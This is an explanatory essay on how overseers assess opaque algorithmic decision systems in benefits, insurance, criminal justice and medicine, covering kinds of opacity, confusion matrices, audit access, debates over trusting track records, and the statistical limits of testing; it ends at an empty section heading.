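# Overseeing opaque AI decision systems through error rates, audits and other proxy measures

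## What is being checked when a decision system cannot be read?

Governments, insurers, lenders and employers use software to score and sort people and make decisions about them. A program may estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, how long a patient will need nursing care, or whether a benefit claim is fraudulent. If the program is a short list of written rules, anyone who doubts a decision can retrace it, but often people cannot follow how a system gets from input to output because it is secret, too complex, or both. Such a system is called opaque, and the computation that turns its input into an output is called its decision process.

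Overseers of opaque systems use proxy measures, which are things they can measure in place of what they want to know. They count errors and compare results between groups. They also commission audits, which are structured checks of a system or institution against stated criteria, and examine how the deployer (the institution that uses the system and answers for its decisions) tests and supervises it. How much they can learn this way depends on what is hidden and what they want to find out.

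### Why people cannot follow a system

In *How the machine thinks*, Burrell (2016) distinguished three sources of opacity in classifiers such as spam filters and credit scores. Companies or states may deliberately keep the system secret, people may lack the technical knowledge to understand it, and machine learning is itself hard to follow because of its scale and because the software derives its rules from past examples instead of receiving them from a programmer.

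Even a simple decision system can be opaque if its owner keeps it secret. A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison, citing among other things his score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates from one to ten how likely a defendant is to commit further crimes. Loomis could see the score, but the company behind COMPAS treats the calculation as a trade secret, as Chesterman recounts in *Through A Glass, Darkly* (2020), so neither Loomis nor his lawyer could examine it or tell whether it was simple or elaborate.

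A system can also be opaque to people who lack the expertise to understand it. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect, using a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted factors and converts the total into a probability. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) points out that auditors can read the weights and see which factors raise a score. The system is still opaque to a parent with no training in statistics, but an expert could help by interpreting it.

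Rystrøm and colleagues class deep neural networks, which pass an input through many layers of numerical weights, and random forests, which combine the results of many decision trees, as systems whose learned logic is hard even for specialists to inspect. They draw no sharp line around the class, since a regression with thousands of variables or thousands of intersecting rules written by programmers can also exceed what a person can hold in mind.

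*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) gives definitions that make these differences more exact. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know at that time all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the steps that bear on whether to believe the result. It is essentially epistemically opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. A process is therefore opaque to a particular person, and that opacity can sometimes end. Disclosure might have ended it for Loomis's lawyer, if the formula was simple enough, and training might end it for the parent in Allegheny County. But no human can check the computation in a large neural network step by step.

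Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, divide Humphreys' "not knowing" further. A person may lack access to the steps, or may have access to all of them but be unable to survey them, meaning to check them all within human limits of time and attention. Publishing a neural network's weights gives people access to the steps but doesn't make them surveyable. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity comes in degrees, which fits the blurred edge that Rystrøm and colleagues describe.

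These kinds of opacity call for different remedies. A court can order a company to disclose a secret, and it can call an expert to interpret a difficult program; Chesterman regards neither task as new to the law. He is more concerned with "naturally opaque" systems such as deep networks, which he thinks require new kinds of explanation, or else a choice between accepting unexplained decisions and keeping machines out of them. *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* (Cofone, 2026) puts more of the blame on secrecy. Cofone argues that even engineers who cannot say why one input produced one output can state what data went in, how they tested the system and what its error rates are. He is right, and oversight by proxy measures would be impossible without that information. His conclusion that opacity "isn't a fact about technology" is harder to accept, because experts who receive a deep network under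 court order may still be unable to explain a given output.

In practice the kinds of opacity overlap. Since 2021 Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a machine-learning model to pick out risky requests for advances on Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes or out of work. DWP's public record of the tool, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes it as a supervised binary classifier, a model that learns from past cases to sort new ones into two classes. DWP withholds the architecture and the description of the training data. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, counted 17 redacted fields, all withheld under a legal exemption for information that could hamper the prevention or detection of crime. Without the architecture, an outsider cannot tell whether the model is a regression that any statistician could read or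 one too complex for any expert to understand.

### Performance, the institution and the reasons

An overseer may want to know how well a system performs, whether the institution using it behaves responsibly, or why the system decided as it did. Cofone's main case, a tool called nH Predict, shows that answering one of these questions can leave the others unanswered. A subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth used the tool to predict how long elderly patients would need care after a hospital stay, and the predictions informed decisions about when to stop paying for that care.

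Evidence on performance came from appeals. According to a lawsuit, patients who appealed a denial won about 90% of the time. This is a reason for alarm, but it is not an error rate for all denials, because fewer than one in 500 denied patients appealed and they were self-selected.

Journalists at the health news outlet STAT found that managers had set clinical staff a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the tool's predictions. This management target would be troubling even if the predictions were good, and no test of the model would have revealed it. In March 2026 a federal court in Minnesota ordered the company to hand over internal documents, including its policies, staff training materials, employee performance records, and papers on how its AI review board operated. Checks of this kind are institutional oversight, which covers the choices, testing, monitoring, appeals and accountability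 of the people who build or deploy a system, rather than the model's computation.

A patient could not learn from the appeal results or the training materials why the tool predicted a short recovery in her case. She would need to know the model's reasons, meaning which features of her case it actually used and how it used them to produce the prediction.

Which question matters most depends on which danger concerns the overseer. Chesterman distinguishes three dangers of opacity. First, it may let inferior decisions go uncorrected, and performance data are directly relevant to that danger. Second, it may conceal impermissible decisions, such as a longer sentence based on race, which he would rule out even if race predicted reoffending. To detect these, the overseer has to know what the system relied on. Third, it may deprive some decisions of legitimacy, above all those of courts, where how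 a decision is reached matters as much as the decision itself. He notes that medicine accepts treatments that work for unknown reasons once trials have shown a benefit. A separate literature addresses whether a good record can similarly justify accepting a decision system.

A model's reasons are easy to confuse with a justification, which is a set of considerations that someone offers in support of the output. A justification can be good even if it played no part in producing the decision. For example, when DWP's advances model rates a request as high risk, an official reviews the request without seeing the rating or learning that the model referred it. If the official then refuses payment because the claimant's documents do not match, the mismatch justifies the refusal. But the official cannot be reporting why the model flagged the request, because they do not know that it did.

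The confusion is more tempting with systems that produce language, because people can ask them for an explanation. Rystrøm and colleagues warn that the answer is not guaranteed to reflect the basis of the decision.

Knowing a system's general rule is also different from knowing the reason for one decision. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a hand-written rule that declines benefits to anyone unemployed for more than six months. Someone who reads the rule knows the reason for every decision made under it, but not the rule's effects, which may fall on women who took maternity leave. In a logistic regression, the general weights alone no longer explain each decision. A heavy weight on recent changes of address explains nothing about a claimant who has not moved, but an expert can still multiply each weight by the claimant's own value to see what drove the score. In a neural network,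 the influence of one feature can depend on many others, so a recent move may usually raise the score without having raised it for a particular claimant.

### Counting errors: a benefit-fraud screen

Performance is the easiest of the three matters to quantify. The standard tool is the confusion matrix, a table that compares a system's outputs with the correct answers. For example, a hypothetical screening system checks 10,000 benefit claims, of which 200 are fraudulent. It flags 180 of the fraudulent claims for an official to investigate and misses 20. It also flags 490 honest claims.

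| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 180 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 200 |
| Honest claims | 490 (false positives) | 9,310 (true negatives) | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

"Positive" here means only that a claim has, or appears to have, the thing the screen looks for. Four rates follow from the table:

- Accuracy is the share of all claims that the screen classifies correctly: (180 + 9,310) / 10,000 = 94.9%.
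- The false positive rate is the share of honest claims that it wrongly flags: 490 / 9,800 = 5%.
- The false negative rate is the share of fraudulent claims that it misses: 20 / 200 = 10%.
- The positive predictive value is the share of flagged claims that are truly fraudulent: 180 / 670, or about 27%.

A vendor could truthfully advertise that the screen is right 95% of the time and catches nine frauds in ten, while a claimants' group could truthfully object that nearly three out of four people it flags are honest. These figures use different denominators. Honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to 1, so the screen flags more honest claims than fraudulent ones even though it flags only a small share of the honest claims and a large share of the fraudulent ones.

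Accuracy is the least informative of the four rates when fraud is rare. A screen that flagged no claims would miss every fraudulent one, giving it a false negative rate of 100%. It would still classify all 9,800 honest claims correctly, so its accuracy would be 98%, three percentage points higher than the working screen's.

The rates also depend on the cut-off. Many screens, including DWP's, produce a probability, and somebody has to choose the level above which a case goes to an official. Suppose the deployer raises the cut-off in the example until the screen flags only 120 fraudulent and 100 honest claims. Accuracy rises to 98.2% and the positive predictive value doubles to about 55%, but the false negative rate goes from 10% to 40%. No statistic can settle whether sparing 390 honest people an investigation is worth missing 60 more frauds, so the deployer has to decide.

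The proportions in the example are plausible. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), a ministerial answer from October 2026, put British benefit fraud at 2.2%. However, the National Audit Office's *DWP Report on Accounts 2025-26* (2026) explains that DWP estimates such levels from samples and as a share of benefit spending, not of claims. Low positive predictive values also occur in practice. Two-thirds of the housing benefit claims that another DWP system flagged over three years were legitimate, according to The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024). The system had done better in its pilot, where two in three of the high-risk cases reviewed had involved a wrong payment, according to Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024).

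Published figures often fill only part of the table. According to Trendall, DWP has disclosed that officials rejected around 7,000 requests flagged by the advances model over three years, a figure that fills one cell. Calculating the positive predictive value also requires the total number of requests flagged, and DWP withholds the scale of the tool's use. DWP's main claim, in its *Universal Credit Advances Model – Fairness Assessment* (2025), is that flagged requests prove fraudulent 2.9 times as often as requests in a random sample. This ratio does not give either rate, since it would be the same for 29% against 10% and for 2.9% against 1%.

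Every cell also depends on ground truth, the record of correct answers used to count errors. In the invented example, the true status of all 10,000 claims is given. DWP has to determine the status of real requests, and it counts a flagged request as correctly flagged if an official refused to pay, so a mistaken refusal counts as a success for the model. To monitor false negatives, the department sends officials a random sample of requests that the model rated as low risk. A deployer that investigated only flagged cases would have no count of the frauds it missed.

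### What an overseer can get access to

With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a system and see its outputs. For the fraud screen, this means submitting made-up claims and noting which ones it flags. The auditor can use this access to run a paired test, changing one feature of a case, holding the rest fixed and comparing the outputs. To fill in the confusion matrix, the auditor also needs claims whose true status is already known.

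White-box access also lets an auditor inspect the model's weights and its activations, the intermediate values it computes on the way to an output. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) includes the ability to fine-tune the model, which means training it further and observing what changes. An auditor with white-box access can look for the features behind a particular flag, as far as the methods of interpretability, research that tries to explain outputs from internal workings, allow. Many arrangements give more than black-box access but less than white-box access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) treats access as a scale that starts with the output alone, moves to the raw score behind it and then goes inward through the network's layers one at a time.

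Access to documents and logs is separate from access to the model, and Casper and colleagues call it outside-the-box access. It covers source code, training data, deployment details and the results of the developer's own tests. For the fraud screen, it would include the memo that set the cut-off and the files on past investigations that are used as ground truth. An auditor may have all of these without seeing the model's weights, or have the weights without knowing how officials use the flags.

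Access to a system tends to depend on a party's role. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a company that runs another firm's model usually has the logs but not the weights or training data, while a regulator who arrives after an incident often starts with only inputs and outputs. Developers' teams have the most access to the model, but *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that outside researchers and users often observe behaviour that never appears in controlled tests. The DWP official who decides on a flagged advance can read the claimant's file but sees no output from the model, which is less than black-box access.

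## Can a good track record justify relying on a system nobody understands?

An overseer who cannot follow a system's decision process can still count how often its outputs are right. Some philosophers hold that a good record, properly established, is reason enough to rely on the system. They argue from medical practice, from a general theory of justified belief, and from the fact that human experts' reasoning is also hard to inspect. Their critics mostly accept that records matter, but doubt that a record can guide a decision in a particular case.

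### The argument from medicine

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London used examples from medicine to argue that a good track record can justify relying on a system nobody understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, though it is still uncertain why it works. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard reject London's conclusion in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (2022), but concede that such examples are a strong argument against banning opaque systems outright.

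London also asks why people expect experts to explain themselves. A structural engineer can explain why a bridge will stand because engineers know most of the causes that matter, such as the loads on the bridge and the properties of its materials, so a good explanation is also good evidence that the bridge will stand. Medical knowledge of causes is much patchier, so a plausible explanation may well be false. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less aggressive operations because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible made cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong. Many people also expected large doses of vitamins to protect against disease, but researchers stopped one trial early because participants taking high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A had more lung cancer and more deaths than the control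 group.

London concludes that where causal knowledge is incomplete, tested accuracy should come before explanation. A less accurate model misses more disease, and London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice", as quoted by Hatherley and colleagues. London also doesn't expect reading a model to supply the missing causal knowledge. For example, one model of hospital readmissions treated a negative cocaine test as a sign that a patient was more likely to return. A doctor who learns this still doesn't know what to change to keep the patient out of hospital.

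The argument for relying on a good track record depends on several safeguards. Regulators should limit each system to the tasks for which developers have validated it, much as they approve a drug for named conditions. Developers should test each system on data from varied settings, then run trials that compare it with current care and measure what happens to patients. Hospitals should keep checking each system's accuracy as their practice changes.

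Without these conditions the comparison with drugs is weak. A drug trial compares patients who received the drug with patients who did not, so it measures the drug's effect directly, while a confusion matrix built from stored cases shows only how often the outputs matched the recorded answers. Lithium is therefore a good precedent for a system that has passed a trial in use, rather than one that has only scored well on old data. The argument also depends on the causes being unknown, so it transfers less easily to questions such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit, where the criteria are already written in law.

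### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek defend a more general principle, which they call computational reliabilism. It comes from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if it results from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman's example is an espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's will probably be good too, but a lucky cup from an unreliable machine is little evidence of how tomorrow's will turn out.

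Durán and Formanek argue that a person is justified in believing the result of a reliable computer simulation, even if nobody could follow all the steps that led to it. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) applies this principle to medical AI, arguing that a doctor can be justified in trusting a chemotherapy dose because the system that calculated it is reliable. Buijsman (2026) quotes this example in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*.

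Goldman's theory requires only that the process be reliable, not that the believer know it is. This would be of little use to an overseer, who has to decide which systems to trust. Durán and Formanek add that anyone who relies on a method of checking must also be able to give reasons for trusting that method. In their example, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated starts from a random distribution of residents. If the program that supplies the random numbers is faulty, the results are untrustworthy however well the rest works. They admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

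Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and calls the evidence for reliability "reliability indicators". He sorts them into three types:

- Technical performance includes accuracy and error rates, and also how developers collected the data, validated the system and dealt with errors.
- Scientific practice covers whether the system's categories and assumptions fit established knowledge of the subject, and whether people with the right expertise helped to build it.
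- Social assessment covers what happens when other researchers debate the outputs, test them and try to replicate them.

These indicators lie outside the algorithm, meaning that people can assess them without tracing how an input became an output. Durán compares them to the reasons scientists trust what they see through a microscope: its makers applied the laws of optics, the observers have the right training, and other scientists can challenge what they report. He also argues that tracing alone could not justify trusting an output. It may show which functions produced the output, but citing those same functions as proof that the output is true would be circular.

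Durán tests the theory on a face classifier built in 2016 by the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, who trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure, meaning it would rank a randomly chosen criminal above a randomly chosen non-criminal about 95% of the time. To check that the network had not just memorised its examples, Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, and its accuracy fell to 48%, about the same as guessing. Durán still judges the classifier unreliable, because who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the classifier's categories have no connection to what researchers know about crime. He also doubts that the accuracy would hold up on a larger and more diverse set of photographs.

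On Durán's version, a good score is necessary but not sufficient. The theory therefore doesn't have to endorse the face classifier, but it is hard to reconcile with London's argument, because radical mastectomy fitted the accepted theory of its day and would have done well on the second type of indicator. Durán can reply that no single indicator is decisive. He also accepts that a system built on data alone can earn trust if its outputs later hold up under scrutiny, for example in clinical trials. But he doesn't say how to weigh indicators that conflict, which an overseer would need to know in the hard cases.

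Assessing the indicators also requires more inside information than the phrase "outside the algorithm" suggests. In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) point out that most users cannot assess the indicators themselves and must rely on independent certifiers. Those certifiers need what Schmidt and Blatt call a construction model, which describes the system's main parts, how they interact, the problems the developers foresaw and how the developers addressed them. This is far less information than a trace of each decision, but black-box access would not provide it.

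### The comparison with human experts

Nobody can trace the computation in a judge's or doctor's brain either. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2018) that critics of opaque AI hold machines to a standard that people do not meet. People who assess loan applicants or the risk of reoffending rely heavily on impressions they cannot put into words, and they often invent reasons afterwards and mistake them for their real ones. The written reasons for an official decision justify it but may not describe the thinking that led to it. Yet in 2018 a committee of the British House of Lords called it unacceptable to deploy any AI system with a substantial impact on a person's life unless it could fully explain its decisions.

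Zerilli and colleagues want explanations of algorithms to resemble everyday explanations of people's behavior, instead of describing the network's internals. They borrow from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explanations in terms of physics, of design, and of beliefs and desires. If Mary stays at home on Saturday night, it is more useful to know that she is saving for a house than to have an inventory of her brain states. Their argument lowers the standard of explanation but still requires one, so it only partly supports relying on a track record alone.

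The psychologist Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues suggest that people demand more of algorithms than of people because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide (reported in Young, 2022).

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Scott Hill reduces the double standard argument to two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and if so, the concern that it should be more transparent is mistaken. The second premise is more doubtful, because even if AI and humans are equally opaque, AI may be easier to make transparent.

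Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, argue that algorithms should meet a higher standard of transparency than people. Engineers can inspect and redesign an algorithm more easily than anyone can inspect or rewire a brain, and because they control the design, they bear more responsibility for what it does. Günther and Kasirzadeh cite the Lion Air crash of a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. The aircraft's stability system relied on a single sensor, and when the sensor failed, the system pushed the nose down. Saying that the system "believed" the plane was climbing would be true in a sense, but engineers had to know about the design to prevent another crash. The case shows that explanations of design can matter, though engineers could read this design, so the opacity was not of the hardest kind. Günther and Kasirzadeh also allow that the higher standard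 is only a default, which might give way if it would keep a valuable but opaque system out of use.

Another difference is that people can answer questions about their decisions. A colleague can ask a doctor whether she took the patient's heart condition into account, or whether she would recommend the same operation to someone ten years older, and judge her answers. Buijsman similarly argues that even an imperfect account of one's own reasoning gives others something to evaluate. People also share norms and common sense, which helps them anticipate each other's mistakes. A machine can make mistakes that nobody would expect from an experienced person. In one of Buijsman's examples, Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the motorway.

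A reliabilist can accept all this and reply that questioning is valuable to the extent that it leads to better decisions, and that researchers can test whether it does. The surgeons who performed radical mastectomies could presumably have answered their colleagues' questions, but their answers would have been wrong. Testing can also uncover strange errors if it covers enough unusual conditions, such as moonlit roads. The comparison with people shows that it is unreasonable to require that someone be able to trace every step of a decision, but it does not show that a track record is enough. People who rely on a human expert's record usually also rely on being able to question the expert and on knowing roughly what kinds of mistake to expect.

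### Which cases does the record cover?

A system is reliable only relative to a class of cases, and each case belongs to many classes. Suppose a diagnostic tool is right for 950 of 1,000 patients (95%). It is right for 873 of the 900 patients under 80 (97%) and for 77 of the 100 who are 80 or over (77%). Both the 95% and the 77% figures apply to an 85-year-old woman. She and her doctor should prefer the 77% figure, but she also belongs to the classes of women, patients at her hospital and people with her other illnesses, and the tool may have a different accuracy rate for each.

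Durán accepts that a system may be reliable only locally. His example is Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that advised on cancer diagnosis and treatment. He describes it as successful in the United States, although journalists found many of IBM's claims exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local doctors' best judgement. The American record therefore could not simply be carried over, although disagreement with local doctors does not prove that the system was wrong. Reliability also depends on the task. A well-known model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk because they usually received intensive care. It correctly predicted who would die under the usual care, but it was dangerous as a guide to who needed care.

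Reliabilists answer that every claim of reliability should specify the task and the class of cases it covers, and that the class should be the narrowest one with enough results. This is sound advice, but narrower classes have fewer results, and someone has to choose where to draw the lines. Understanding the system would help with that choice. Testers who know that the tool depends heavily on bone density can check how it performs on patients whose density is unusual, whereas testers of an opaque system have to guess which groups to examine.

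Even an accuracy rate for the right class of patients does not show whether the tool is right about a particular patient. At 77% accuracy, the tool is wrong about 23 in every 100 such patients, and the 85-year-old could be one of them. Reliabilists reply that justification does not guarantee truth, and that a doctor who prescribes a drug that helps most patients like this one does not know that it will help her either. This is convincing as an account of what to believe, because without further evidence the doctor should be about 77% confident in the tool's diagnosis. But Buijsman distinguishes being justified in believing an output from being justified in using a system to make decisions about people. The second needs more argument, especially if those people have a moral or legal claim to reasons.

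Reliabilists also have to say how high the rate must be. Schmidt and Blatt find no adequate threshold in the theory and argue that no single figure can suit all uses, because the standard rises with the stakes. In an example they adapt from philosophy, you drive past your bank on Friday, see a long queue, and go home because you remember that the bank opens on Saturdays. Your memory is good enough if a late deposit would cost you a small fine, but if a late deposit would be disastrous, you ought to go and check. Similarly, a police officer who uses a robot's radiation map to search a suspected bomb laboratory needs a more reliable map than someone with little to lose.

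Paul Humphreys, whose definitions of opacity started much of this debate, has objected that reliability depends on how bad a system's errors are as well as how often they occur. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) reports his view that a radical and egregious error has a distinct effect on how reliable a system should seem, however rare such errors are. The objection works against any reliabilist who relies on one overall error rate, but overseers can instead set separate limits for false positives, for false negatives and for the worst errors of each kind. To set these limits, they have to judge which harms matter most, which they can't learn from the system's track record.

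### When should a user overrule the system?

Most high-stakes systems advise a person who makes the final decision, so the important measure is how often that person is right. Schmidt and Blatt give the example of a robot's screen that labels an object "door, 100%". A novice may take this as certain, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more cautious. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable process for one user and an unreliable one for another.

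A good track record does not show a user which of a system's outputs are wrong. Suppose a system is right in 90% of yes-or-no cases, its user is right in 80%, and their errors are independent. The system is right and the user wrong in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of cases, and the reverse happens in 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%. They therefore disagree in 26% of cases, and the system is right in 18/26, or about 69%, of those. A user who knows only the two records should defer every time, which makes her review pointless. If she always keeps her own answer, she gains nothing from the system. Together they can do better than 90% only if something besides the records helps her recognise the 8% of cases in which she is right and the system is wrong.

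Experiments suggest that people are bad at judging how much to rely on a system. In a study that Buijsman describes, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, with advice from a system that was 86% accurate. They were right 53.9% of the time, slightly less often than a control group without advice (55.5%), because they stuck to their first answer in 72% of the cases where the system disagreed with them. People can also rely on a system too much. In another study, 181 professional recruiters evaluated 44 job candidates, and those with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one. The more accurate system seems to have made recruiters less careful, since they spent less time and clicked less often.

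*Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of more than 100 studies in which people with AI advice often did better than people alone. On average, however, the combination did not outperform the better of the two working alone, and on prediction tasks it did significantly worse.

Hatherley and colleagues use this gap between a system's accuracy and its results to argue that preferring an accurate but opaque model could itself be the lethal prejudice London describes. Some clinicians want a tool mainly to point out suspicious parts of an image, which they then examine themselves. For that purpose, they may care more about understanding why it marked an area than about its accuracy. If doctors ignore or misread a highly accurate opaque model, a less accurate one that they understand could do patients more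 good. The argument shows that this could happen, but finding out whether it does in a given hospital would require a trial there. London already asks for trials that measure benefits to patients, so the two sides are closer on this point than their language suggests.

It is also uncertain whether explanations would solve the user's problem. Buijsman thinks they can help but acknowledges that the usual kinds, such as scores for the importance of each feature and descriptions of what would have changed the output, have done little or nothing to improve people's decisions in experiments. He attributes this to the explanation methods, which also fail to help people predict what the system will do next. In a few studies, explanations designed for the particular task did reduce excessive reliance and improve results. In another study, people solved puzzles with a chatbot that gave answers either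 with or without explanations. Those who saw only answers relied on it more, and continued to do so after its accuracy dropped.

Ferrario and colleagues defend reliabilism by assessing the person and the system together, as one process with a fixed procedure for consulting the AI. A patient or regulator is justified in accepting the result if that process is reliable, and has reason to trust it if the pair has regularly done better than either would alone. Other evidence includes training in how the system fails, clear rules for overriding it, and having it report its uncertainty or decline to answer. This is a good answer for a regulator deciding whether to permit a system. It is less useful to a doctor treating a patient because, as Ferrario and colleagues concede, measuring joint performance requires the correct answers, which she doesn't have when she must decide. A well-designed procedure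 can still give her some of the information she lacks, for example by warning her that a case is unlike those on which developers tested the system.

Buijsman would rather change the system's role so that a person can explain the decision without referring to the AI. He advises against having the AI produce something close to the final decision and leaving a person to check it. DWP's advances model partly follows this advice, because the official bases the decision on the claimant's documents without seeing the model's rating. However, the model still influences whose documents get checked, and the official cannot explain that selection.

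### Is an opaque system needed at all?

London's argument matters most if accuracy and understanding conflict, as many researchers have assumed they do. Hatherley and colleagues recount that the US defence research agency DARPA described an inherent tension between the two when it launched a programme on explainable AI in 2016. Zerilli and colleagues likewise say that deep networks tend to outperform methods that are easier to inspect.

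In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that many high-stakes decisions don't require a choice between accuracy and a model people can understand. Her claim chiefly concerns structured data, where each case is a row of meaningful facts such as a person's age or number of previous arrests. She argued that simple models often do about as well as complex ones on such data once analysts have prepared it carefully. Her best-known example is COMPAS, the secret tool that scored Eric Loomis. On records from a Florida county, a model consisting of a few short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS did. Rudin expected such results more generally because, when many different models fit the data almost equally well, there is a fair chance that at least one is simple enough to understand. She acknowledged that finding it can take more computing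 and more expert work than training an opaque model.

Later research gives Rudin some support. Buijsman cites four studies from 2020 to 2022 that found no clear inverse relation between accuracy and explainability. These studies do not show that an interpretable model can always match an opaque one. Hatherley and colleagues note that restricting a model to make it easier to understand often reduces its accuracy. Rudin's case is also much stronger for tables of facts than for images or free text, where a pixel or word means little by itself. Any loss of accuracy therefore has to be measured for each task.

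A reliabilist has no reason to resist an interpretable model that performs as well as an opaque one. London objects to a blanket preference for simpler models, even when they are less accurate. He also warns that a linear model or a set of rules can be too large for anyone to step through, and that people may mistake a readable model's correlations for causes. Neither problem is a reason to choose an equally accurate opaque model instead.

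If Rudin is even partly right, a good record does not by itself justify choosing an opaque system. The deployer should also have compared the system with the best interpretable model it could build, on the same cases and by the same measures. DWP defends its advances model mainly by comparing it with random selection, which doesn't show whether a short list of published rules or a simple regression would have done as well.

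## How much does a measured error rate establish?

A deployer that compares an opaque system with a simpler model, or with the people who used to make the decisions, needs an error rate for each. Each rate is an estimate based on a limited number of cases that people chose and marked as right or wrong. It can mislead if there are too few cases, if they differ from the ones the system handles in use, or if the marking was wrong. Testing more cases of the same kind fixes only the first problem.

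### Sampling error and the rule of three

Take again the diagnostic tool that was right for 77 of 100 patients aged 80 or over. Another 100 patients of the same kind would probably give a slightly different figure, even if nothing about the tool had changed. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in a stated share of samples, usually 95%. For a proportion p measured on n cases, the usual approximation is:

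p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.77 and n = 100, the margin is about 8 percentage points, so the interval runs from 69% to 85%. For the full group of 1,000 patients, 950 of whom the tool diagnosed correctly, the interval runs from 93.6% to 96.4%. Because the margin formula divides by the square root of n, halving the margin requires four times as many cases.

The formula breaks down when testers find no errors at all. The margin is then zero, which would mean that ten clean trials prove a system perfect. A better method starts from the chance of a clean run. If a system fails on a fraction p of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance that it gets through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean run is the one that makes this chance 5%:

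(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. The result, known as the rule of three, is that after n trials without a failure, the upper 95% bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

At 95% confidence, 300 trials without a failure show at most that the failure rate is below 1%. A system that failed once in 100 cases would still pass all 300 trials about 5% of the time, and one that failed once in 200 would pass them 22% of the time. Showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in n trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, so a tester who expects one failure needs about 474 trials instead of 300 to show a rate below 1%.

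The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same. If developers change a model after it fails, or a vendor ships an update, the earlier trials tested a different program, so the count of trials starts again.

### Failures too rare to test for

For some systems, even 1 in 100,000 is far too high. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers programs that control aircraft and nuclear reactors, which were usually required to have a chance of failure between one in ten million and one in a billion for a mission of one to ten hours. A program that meets the strictest version of this requirement fails on average once in ten billion hours. Engineers would expect to wait more than a million years to see a failure if they tested one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

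Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, examined two ways around the problem. One is to fix bugs as they turn up and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required standard, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

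Engineers can also have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If two versions each fail once in a million inputs, and their failures are independent, they will fail together only once in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence predicts. Likewise, an agency that has one AI model check another cannot multiply the two models' error rates unless it has shown that their errors are independent.

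The most extreme of these figures depend on the program handling about ten inputs a second. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that a slow system is easier to test if testers can feed it inputs faster than they would arrive in real use. A program that receives one input a day could reach the same standard after 16 months of testing at ten inputs a second. A benefit-fraud screen is similar, since a computer can score hundreds of thousands of stored claims quickly. However, somebody must also determine whether each output is correct, and for decisions about people this usually limits testing more than computing speed does. An official who can check 20 claims a day would need 15,000 working days, or more than 60 years, to check 300,000.

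Testing can establish error rates of one in 100 or one in 1,000, which is enough for many ordinary decisions, but it cannot show that the rare, disastrous errors that worried Humphreys occur below a very low rate. Butler and Finelli saw a choice between relaxing the requirement for such a low rate and giving up on confirming it by experiment, and wrote that "neither option is very appealing". A deployer can reduce this problem by restricting what the system may do without a person's approval, so that less depends on a failure rate nobody can measure.

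### Cases unlike those tested

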